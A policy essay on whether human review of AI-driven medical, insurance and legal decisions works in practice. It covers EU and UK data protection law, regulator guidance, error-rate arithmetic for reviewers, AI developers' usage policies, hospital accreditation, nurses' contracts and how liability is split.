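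Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. The person can then usually contest the result, give their side and demand that a human intervene. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

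The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an incentive to add a human to an automated decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that doing so may take the decision outside the article, and that the person affected may learn little about what the human did. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2018 guidelines. They wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

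In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

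The reasoning should extend to medical and legal software. If an insurer's staff are not allowed to depart from a projected discharge date, the projection is in substance the decision, even if an employee signs the letter. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so how often people follow the software may become evidence in court. That evidence could count against a company whose software is very accurate, because its reviewers will rightly agree with it nearly always. The company would have to show that they examined the cases before agreeing.

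### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new wording, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful.

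The Act relaxes the old ban for most purposes. A company may now make significant decisions by software alone if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ban still applies to decisions based on health data, with exceptions much like the EU's. A British lender therefore needs to know whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved to determine which safeguards it must provide. For a British health insurer, whether reviewers are meaningfully involved may determine whether the decision is lawful.

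In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said that reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. A doctor who signs one denial a second would fail this requirement. Reviewers should also weigh other relevant factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against the system.

The British test depends on what overseers actually did, whereas the AI Act's test depends on what they are able to do. A doctor who has all five of Article 14's abilities but never opens a file would pass the AI Act's test and fail the British one. The British wording is closer to the California and Arizona insurance laws, and just as hard for one person to enforce.

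### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, is a more practical guide than any of these laws. The report uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides the task further. Information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly, and an intervention has to be feasible at that moment.

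The relevant information has to include more than the AI collected, which was all that Doctronic's doctors had. Gaube and colleagues add that warning signs are of little use if they arrive late or are scattered across several systems. For example, a nurse may have recorded an infection in one program while the discharge tool runs in another.

Competence means knowing both the field and how the particular system fails. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases, and its makers relied on oncologists to catch these errors. According to the EDPS, many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system with confidence. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures during training.

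The time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

Formal authority to override a system is easy to undermine. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. A reviewer has authority in practice only if disagreeing carries no penalty, including an indirect one such as missing a daily target.

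Even a reviewer with all of this may not want to intervene. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This should worry anyone relying on insurers' medical directors, because a well-informed doctor with plenty of time may still refuse care that the employer would rather not pay for. Better working conditions won't solve that problem, which requires an outside reviewer or a different source of pay for the doctor.

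Finally, oversight has to leave a record that someone can check afterwards. A useful record shows which documents the reviewer opened, what the AI displayed at the time, and what the reviewer concluded and why. Without one, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what the reviewer saw if the software has since changed. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. But those logs don't have to show what the reviewer read, and six months is short because a dispute over care can take years.

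### When review makes results worse

A reviewer can have everything on that list and still lower accuracy. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. She observed that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working.

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 3% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs.

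| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 300 | 180 (120 corrected) |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 194 |
| Total wrong | 300 | 374 |

The reviewer is reasonably careful and leaves 98% of the 9,700 correct outputs alone. But the other 2% is 194 outputs, which outnumber a large share of the 300 errors.

The condition that DocBot's doctors faced can be rewritten as a threshold for the AI's error rate. Let *e* be that rate, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. If all mistakes cost the same, review improves accuracy only when

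*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which gives *e* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *s*)

The threshold is an AI error rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 4.8%. If the AI erred in 6% of cases, the same reviewer would correct 240 errors and introduce 188. So a hospital might add a review step that helps, then buy a more accurate model, after which the step introduces more errors than it corrects, even though the reviewers work as they did before.

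One remedy is to have a colleague confirm each override, of which there are only 314. If the colleague blocks half of the mistaken overrides and none of the good ones, the reviewer spoils 97 cases instead of 194, and review becomes worthwhile. But disagreeing with the AI then takes even more effort.

Another option is to review only the cases the system flags as uncertain. Suppose it flags 2,000 cases, which contain 200 of the 300 errors. A reviewer with the same rates of correction and error would fix 80 of those errors and make 36 correct results wrong, while reviewing a fifth of the cases. This approach depends on how well the system flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. The 100 errors among the other 8,000 cases would go unnoticed unless someone also checked a sample of them.

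### What the calculation leaves out

If an uncorrected AI error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled output, the threshold becomes *f* ÷ (*f* + *k* × *s*). With *k* = 10, it falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. In the example, review is worth having once an AI error does about 1.6 times as much harm as a spoiled output. That ratio is plausible for prescriptions, where the AI might approve a dangerous renewal and the reviewer might require an unnecessary appointment. In other settings the reviewer's mistakes do more harm than the AI's, which raises the threshold.

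It still leaves out the reasons for human decisions that are unrelated to accuracy, such as giving the patient a hearing and having someone answer for the result. These are real benefits, but an organisation that accepts 74 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases to get them should say so openly and ask whether it could offer the hearing only to people who want one.

The example's most serious omission, for anyone running such a system, is that errors can cluster. It treats the 300 errors as separate accidents. If 200 of them instead came from one faulty update that misreads a laboratory's new report format, a reviewer with a 40% chance of catching each error would have less than a 1% chance (0.6¹⁰) of missing all of the first ten. A reviewer who then stopped the system would prevent most of the other 190, which is far better than correcting 40% of them. This is a strong argument for keeping a person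 involved even when case-by-case review looks useless.

It works only under certain conditions. If the fault produces errors that are hard to see, the reviewer may miss all 200. If ten reviewers each catch one, each may take it for an isolated slip. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A company with only real-time oversight will keep correcting the same mistake. They add a third layer for compliance with laws and contracts.

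### How an organisation can measure its own oversight

Software usually records the time spent on each case, so nobody has to collect it separately. A very short time can prove that no review took place, since nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a long time proves much less because a reviewer can leave a file open while answering email. How the time varies with file length is more revealing. If a four-page file and a 400-page file both take 40 seconds, nobody is reading the longer one. The measure loses most of its value once managers set a minimum time, because reviewers learn to wait before they click.

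The override rate seems more relevant but is easy to misread. In the example, the reviewer overrides 314 of 10,000 outputs, or 3.1%, but 62% of those overrides are mistakes, and the reviewer misses 180 of the AI's errors. Somebody who overrode 3.1% of outputs at random would have the same override rate. Because that rate almost matches the AI's error rate of 3%, a manager could reasonably conclude that the reviewer was finding the errors.

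The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This rate alone doesn't show whether oversight was working. It would be excellent if the system was right in those cases and officers caught its errors in the other 5%, but alarming if they were accepting recommendations without considering them.

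Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases is more useful. If colleagues override 3% of outputs, a reviewer who overrides at the same rate would still have no overrides in 100 cases about one time in 20, so that result may be chance. No overrides in 500 cases is almost certainly not chance. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by overturning correct outputs.

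Planting errors in AI output directly measures the share of errors a reviewer catches, which the override rate can't. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals. Operators learn immediately whether they spotted each one. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI reports, and a law firm could put an invented case in a draft, as long as someone reliably removes them before they reach a patient or a court.

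Estimating how often a reviewer catches errors takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 30, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because the people who invent them choose mistakes they already know about. If a company plants one error in every ten cases, it measures how reviewers behave when errors are common, but the real danger is inattention when errors are rare. Tests with planted errors also don't measure how many correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

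The company can estimate both kinds of mistake by having a second reviewer check a sample of decisions. It should sample approvals and overrides separately. In the example, 9,686 outputs were approved, 180 of them wrongly, so a random sample of 500 approvals would contain about nine errors. The 314 overrides are few enough to check in full. The second reviewer should not know what the AI or the first reviewer concluded. The EDPS calls this a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that it avoids bias from the earlier judgement.

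Second reviewers can be wrong too, and two competent people may disagree without either making an error. In at least some of the sampled cases, the second reviewer should start from the original records or a fresh interview rather than the AI's summary. The EDPS also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that a random sample may contain too few people from a small group to show that the system fails them. It suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

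A small law firm can't use most of these statistics, because at 20 filings a month it would take years to get a reliable rate. It could still test both accuracy and understanding by having a colleague check one filing a month from scratch and ask the signer to explain the argument without notes.

These figures also don't measure whether reviewers feel free to disagree. To find out, someone has to look at what happened to the employees who disagreed most, including their appraisals, their workloads and whether they still work there. Companies have little reason to investigate this themselves. The EDPS recommends regular external audits and describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations rotate the people in supervisory roles and publish the results of oversight tests.

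### Whether oversight rules mainly supply someone to blame

Critics such as Ben Green argue that oversight rules mainly help organisations escape responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which leaves the overseer to take the blame after an accident.

Some laws have given companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. Article 22 of the GDPR offers a company lighter duties if a human takes part. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

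The criticism is weaker against rules that put the duty on the organisation. Under the AI Act, the developer has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to assign it to competent people who have authority. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties, which the reviewer does not owe personally. But a doctor or lawyer acting as the reviewer still faces malpractice suits and professional discipline over the decision, and an injured patient may find it easier to sue the doctor than to prove that the hospital set an impossible workload.

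Removing the human would not by itself make companies more accountable. A patient harmed by a fully automated decision would still have to show that the software was defective, and would be less likely to find someone who knew the case. New EU product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, should help. Bauer notes that the rules require companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

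A fairer rule would assign blame according to who controlled the conditions of review. A reviewer who had ten minutes and the full record but did not open it would be at fault, while the company would be at fault if it allowed only 30 seconds. After a failure, the EDPS wants organisations to examine the system's design, alerts and procedures before they blame the operator. The records used to measure oversight would supply the evidence, though a company could also use them to discipline reviewers who read slowly. A law could prevent that by barring employers from penalising a reviewer for a reasoned override or for the time it took.

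Bauer argues that until the AI Act's duties apply, contracts, if anything, will determine whether there is a capable human behind an AI product. Bauer overlooks the GDPR and the professional rules, but a hospital buying diagnostic software today does have to negotiate most of the conditions for reviewing it.

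## Rules that companies set for themselves and by contract

Some contracts already require human review of the kinds of work that the EU's duties for high-risk systems will cover only from December 2027. AI developers require it in the terms of use for their models, and nurses' unions have begun to bargain over AI in hospitals. These private rules can take effect quickly because no legislature has to pass them, but the patients and clients they are meant to protect can seldom enforce them.

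### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI supply models that other companies build into medical, insurance and legal products. Both published revised terms in October 2026 that took effect in November.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, lists 11 high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, insurance decisions and the outcome of civil cases. When a customer uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to make a recommendation about someone in one of these areas, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" it and have authority to change it. The review must happen before the advice reaches that person or the decision takes effect. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one. They remain responsible for the result.

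OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A separate rule bars them from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law and insurance "without human review".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews advice | A qualified person, licensed if the law requires it | A licensed professional, if the advice requires a licence |
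| Who reviews decisions | A qualified person with authority to change them | A human |
| Must the person affected know that AI was used? | Yes | The usage policies don't require it |
| Decisions in the person's favour | Some need no review | No exemption |
| Special permission | Tailored contracts for some government customers | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |

OpenAI's rule on decisions is looser about who reviews them. Read literally, it would let an insurance clerk with no medical training review a denial, although the law in states such as California would still require a clinician. The phrase "appropriate involvement" is also vague, since it could mean that a doctor approves each answer or that one advised on the product's design.

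Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions resembles the state insurance laws. An insurer may let Claude approve care that a clinician has ordered, or pay a claim, without human review. Partial approvals do not qualify, so if Claude offered fewer days of rehabilitation than the doctor had requested, a reviewer would have to check the decision.

Anthropic also exempts work in which the model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". This is sensible for a program that adds up days spent abroad, but it may also exempt a system like Cigna's PxDx, which compared claims with preset criteria. Anthropic could reply that the exemption does not cover medical-necessity decisions, because it lists them as high-risk. The insurer would reply that people exercised the judgement when they set the criteria, as one could argue for Cigna.

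For most other work, Anthropic's rule is stricter than the regulators' schemes in Utah and England. If Doctronic's system ran on Claude, the company would struggle to move to phase two, in which doctors review renewals only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. It could claim Anthropic's exemption for carrying out a decision the first doctor already made, but the AI also has to judge whether the patient's new symptoms matter. A firm like Garfield.Law that used Claude could not switch to checking only a sample of the court papers it prepares for individuals.

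Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest or what sentence a judge should impose, even if a person reviews the suggestion. A judge may use Claude for legal research, and a court may use it to recommend the outcome of a civil case if a qualified person reviews the recommendation.

### Advice from the developers' own chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved. ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, although many users had concluded that it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson read the change as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for what its models produce.

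The 2026 wording makes it clearer that the rule applies to companies that build tools for others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump in their own neck is not breaking it, but a start-up that sold the same answers in its own app would need a licensed professional. OpenAI itself does not promise that a professional will check ChatGPT's answers to its users.

There are reasons to treat an app that a clinic recommends differently from a general chatbot. Patients may trust the app more, and requiring a doctor's involvement in every chatbot answer would end a service that people without doctors use. Even so, the difference suggests that the rule protects OpenAI at least as much as it protects patients.

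### Who can enforce a usage policy

Anthropic can warn a customer, slow down its access or end that access. OpenAI can also withdraw access. Neither company's policy names a customer that has lost access for skipping human review.

Violations of this rule are hard for a developer to detect. It may see that an insurer has asked its model to assess 1,000 claims, but the doctor's review happens later, in the insurer's own software. The developer could ask how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the output, as Utah asks Doctronic to report how often its doctors agree with the AI. Neither usage policy requires such reports. A developer also loses revenue when it drops a large customer, and the customer can move to a competitor with looser terms.

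The patient is not a party to the contract between the insurer and the developer. US courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit that person. Anthropic writes that its requirements "are meant to protect individuals", which would help a patient argue that the contract was meant to benefit them, but commercial contracts often rule out claims by outsiders.

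The policies may be more useful as evidence. A patient suing an insurer for negligence could point out that the insurer had agreed to meaningful review and then allowed its doctors a second per case. Cornelißen (2026) makes a similar point to German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*. Most of the new text clarifies rules that Anthropic says it already enforced, but a customer or a company's own lawyers can now quote the wording.

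The clarification matters most for insurers. In its previous update, Anthropic limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. An insurer could have argued that a recommendation to its own medical director never reached a consumer. That argument is much weaker because the 2026 list includes coverage and prior authorization decisions.

### What hospitals have agreed to

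The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets most of the programme's conditions. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers seven areas, including governance, data security and staff training. It warns that relying too much on AI could diminish human judgement in clinical decisions, but does not reserve any decision for a clinician.

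Testing by hospitals can reveal problems that no individual reviewer can see. Hospitals should ask developers how they tested a tool, check it on local patients and keep checking it after updates. They should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork. Local testing could have exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's high error rate much sooner.

The guidance also calls for hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them. Its examples are all software failures: unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a tool that gets much worse after an update. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, notes that the term "patient safety event" commonly covers omissions that could cause harm. By that definition, a hospital should also report a doctor's failure to stop a bad recommendation.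 Reports of near misses would be just as valuable, because a nurse who stops a wrong dose shows that human review can work.

CHAI followed on 27 May 2026 with detailed playbooks, which it says set baseline controls that each organisation can adapt to its circumstances (CHAI, 2026). A week later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals and health systems. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. Certification does not involve assessing individual AI products or deciding which uses are appropriate, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026).

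A hospital could therefore probably earn the certificate while its doctors approved AI-drafted treatment plans in 15 seconds each, unless inspectors happened to check review times. A hospital that expects to do badly also does not have to apply. The Joint Commission could achieve much more by adding a few requirements to its ordinary accreditation standards, since few hospitals can afford to lose Medicare's money. The objection is that compliance would cost too much for rural hospitals and community health centres, which have few people who could test software and might give up useful tools instead.

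The American Medical Association advises health systems to decide which executives are accountable for AI before adopting it. This helps because an executive can change the workload and the doctor usually can't. But a hospital also needs to decide, task by task, who may overrule the software. For example, it might let the bedside nurse dismiss a sepsis alert with a stated reason, but let only the treating doctor change a projected discharge date. Without a written rule, a nurse who disagrees with the software has to guess whether the hospital will back her.

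### What nurses have won in their contracts

On 12 January 2026, nurses at three New York hospital systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, went on strike over pay, staffing levels, health benefits, workplace violence and AI. According to Fortune (2026), about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified three-year contracts with AI protections on 11 February, while those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal. Ten days later, 93% of voters at NewYork-Presbyterian approved a revised deal, ending their 41-day strike.

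Public descriptions of what the nurses won on AI are brief. NYSNA's *Victory*, the union's announcement, lists "safeguards against artificial intelligence", and HealthDay reports limits on its use. These phrases could mean anything from advance notice of a new tool to a ban on disciplining nurses who override one.

The NewYork-Presbyterian contract includes protections against AI, which the union says are the first in these nurses' contracts. WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) calls the contract the first ever with such protections, but other nurses had already won some. In late 2025, 25,000 nurses at the University of California ratified a four-year contract that guarantees them "a central role in selecting, designing, and validating" new technology, including AI (National Nurses United, *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*). The same contract protects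 nurses' professional judgement in decisions about moving them between facilities, but that protection does not concern software.

The first contract for nurses at Sutter Davis, a California hospital, gives them a say in how the hospital introduces AI, so that it "enhances, not diminishes, patient care" (National Nurses United's *Davis nurses approve first contract*). The contract also sets up a committee, controlled by staff nurses, that meets with management about patient care.

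A say in choosing the tool is worth having, since the nurses who would receive its alerts have good reason to ask how many are false. But it does little for a nurse who later disagrees with a particular output. To protect that nurse, a contract would have to bar the hospital from disciplining anyone for an override with a stated reason, or counting the extra time against them. The hospital should still be able to retrain nurses whose overrides repeatedly harm patients.

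Unions are much better placed than patients or AI developers to enforce such a clause. Their members see every day how the hospital uses the software and know at once if a manager raises a target. Most US union contracts also provide a grievance procedure that ends in binding arbitration, so a union doesn't have to wait for an injured patient to sue. After the vote in New York, the union's president, Nancy Hagans, said that "the fight to enforce these contracts" was beginning.

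But a union's first duty is to its members. It may oppose a tool that would help patients but reduce the number of nurses, or it may trade an AI clause for higher pay. Few of the people who approve insurance denials could rely on union bargaining, because medical directors often supervise others and federal labour law does not protect supervisors' right to bargain.

### Training juniors when AI does the entry-level work

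Junior doctors and lawyers have traditionally learned by doing routine work that a senior colleague corrects. If AI does that work, they may end up reviewing it without ever having done it themselves. Inexperienced reviewers were also the most easily misled in several of the experiments on wrong AI advice.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI asks hospitals to train staff in each tool's proper use and limits, and suggests broader courses in AI literacy. It does not ask that staff practice working without AI. A trainee radiologist can complete such a course and know that the software sometimes misses cancers, but still be unable to find one it has missed.

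Clients used to pay for the hours in which trainee lawyers practised without AI. The trainee solicitor in Channel 4's comparison with Garfield presumably learned something from four hours of drafting, but a client who can get court papers for £120 has no reason to pay for that training. The law firm would have to pay instead, and since the trainee may leave for a competitor in three years, every firm has some reason to let others do the training.

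Regulators could remove part of that advantage by requiring everyone to do some unaided work before they qualify. This would raise the cost of entering the professions, and trainees might spend those hours on tasks nobody will do by hand again. The requirement should therefore cover the skills a reviewer needs, such as reading a scan or deciding which argument serves the client, but not formatting a bundle of evidence.

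AI could also make some training better. A hospital might give a trainee 20 stored mammograms a week from women whose later diagnoses are known, including some that the software misread. The trainee would record a finding before seeing the software's answer, then learn the diagnosis the same day instead of two years later. In a law firm, a trainee could outline an argument before opening the AI's draft, then explain to a supervisor why the two differ. These exercises would take perhaps an hour or two a week, far less than the routine work they would replace, but it is unclear whether they would teach as much.

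### Who pays for an error that a human approved

A patient injured by an AI system's bad recommendation can usually sue the doctor who approved it. In the United States, a hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, but often not for that of independent doctors who work there. The system's developer is harder to sue successfully. The patient has to show that the software was defective, and the developer can answer that its customer had agreed to have a professional check the output.

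Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use their terms to shift liability towards users. In it, Brenda Leong, a lawyer who heads an AI practice, argues that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. Her argument is fair for someone who uses a chatbot at home, but a patient whose clinic uses one has not chosen it.

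The developer's terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them and can still sue the developer. They matter more between the developer and its customer, because they may determine whether one has to reimburse the other. The developer makes the customer responsible for reviewing the AI's work, and the customer assigns that review to a doctor. The doctor can't pass the responsibility to anyone else, although a malpractice insurer can cover the cost of a claim.

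This arrangement gives a company a reason to keep the doctor but little reason to give the doctor time. Suppose a company handles 100,000 cases a year and the AI gets 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers who cost $100 an hour catch 100 of these errors if they spend one minute on each case, and 600 if they spend ten. Each error that gets through does $5,000 of harm on average. (For simplicity, the reviewers never spoil a correct output.)

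The extra nine minutes per case take 15,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. They prevent 500 more errors, which would have done $2.5 million of harm, so longer review is clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together. The company will see it that way only if it bears enough of the harm itself:

share of the harm the company pays for > extra cost of review ÷ extra harm prevented = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

If the doctors' own insurance pays for half the harm, the company pays at most the other half, and one-minute review is cheaper for it. When the company pays half, it saves $1.5 million on salaries and pays $1.25 million more for injuries. Even a company that cares about patients could choose one-minute review simply by following its budget.

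### Moving more of the liability to companies

Legislators could make the deployer pay for every negligent approval, whether or not it employs the reviewer. Long before AI, legal scholars proposed moving malpractice liability from doctors to hospitals, and the argument is stronger now because the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day. Doctors who never pay damages may take less care, though they would still face professional discipline. Small clinics might also stop using helpful software because they can't judge its risks or afford the insurance.

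Making the developer pay has a different advantage, because the developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The EU's new product liability rules support this by making it easier to prove that software was defective. But a developer can't stop a clinic from using a tool tested on adults to read children's scans, and the maker of a general chatbot can't foresee most of its uses. Developers might also raise prices or withdraw from medicine, which would hurt people who have no doctor. If the developer paid all the damages, the hospital would have even less reason to pay for careful review.

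Dividing the liability seems better. The developer would answer for defects in the software, and the deployer for the conditions of review. Courts would still have trouble with many cases, such as a tumour that the software scored as low risk and a radiologist missed in a 20-second review. A law could help by presuming the review inadequate unless the deployer can produce records of what the reviewer opened and how much time they had. Companies would then have a reason to keep such records, but also to make them look good, so someone independent would have to check a sample.

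None of these changes would be enough where injured people rarely sue. If only one victim in ten obtained compensation, the company in the example would pay for at most 10% of the harm, even if it were legally liable for all of it. To raise that share to 60%, courts would have to award six times the actual loss. Fines based on audits are more practical for errors that victims can't see, such as a wrong insurance denial that looks like a routine letter.

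Malpractice insurers could act without a new law. They already set premiums for hospitals and law firms, and could offer lower premiums to those that give reviewers enough time and test them with planted errors. An insurer can demand the records before it renews a policy, which no patient can do. But it loses money only when somebody files a claim, so it too would have little interest in errors that nobody discovers.
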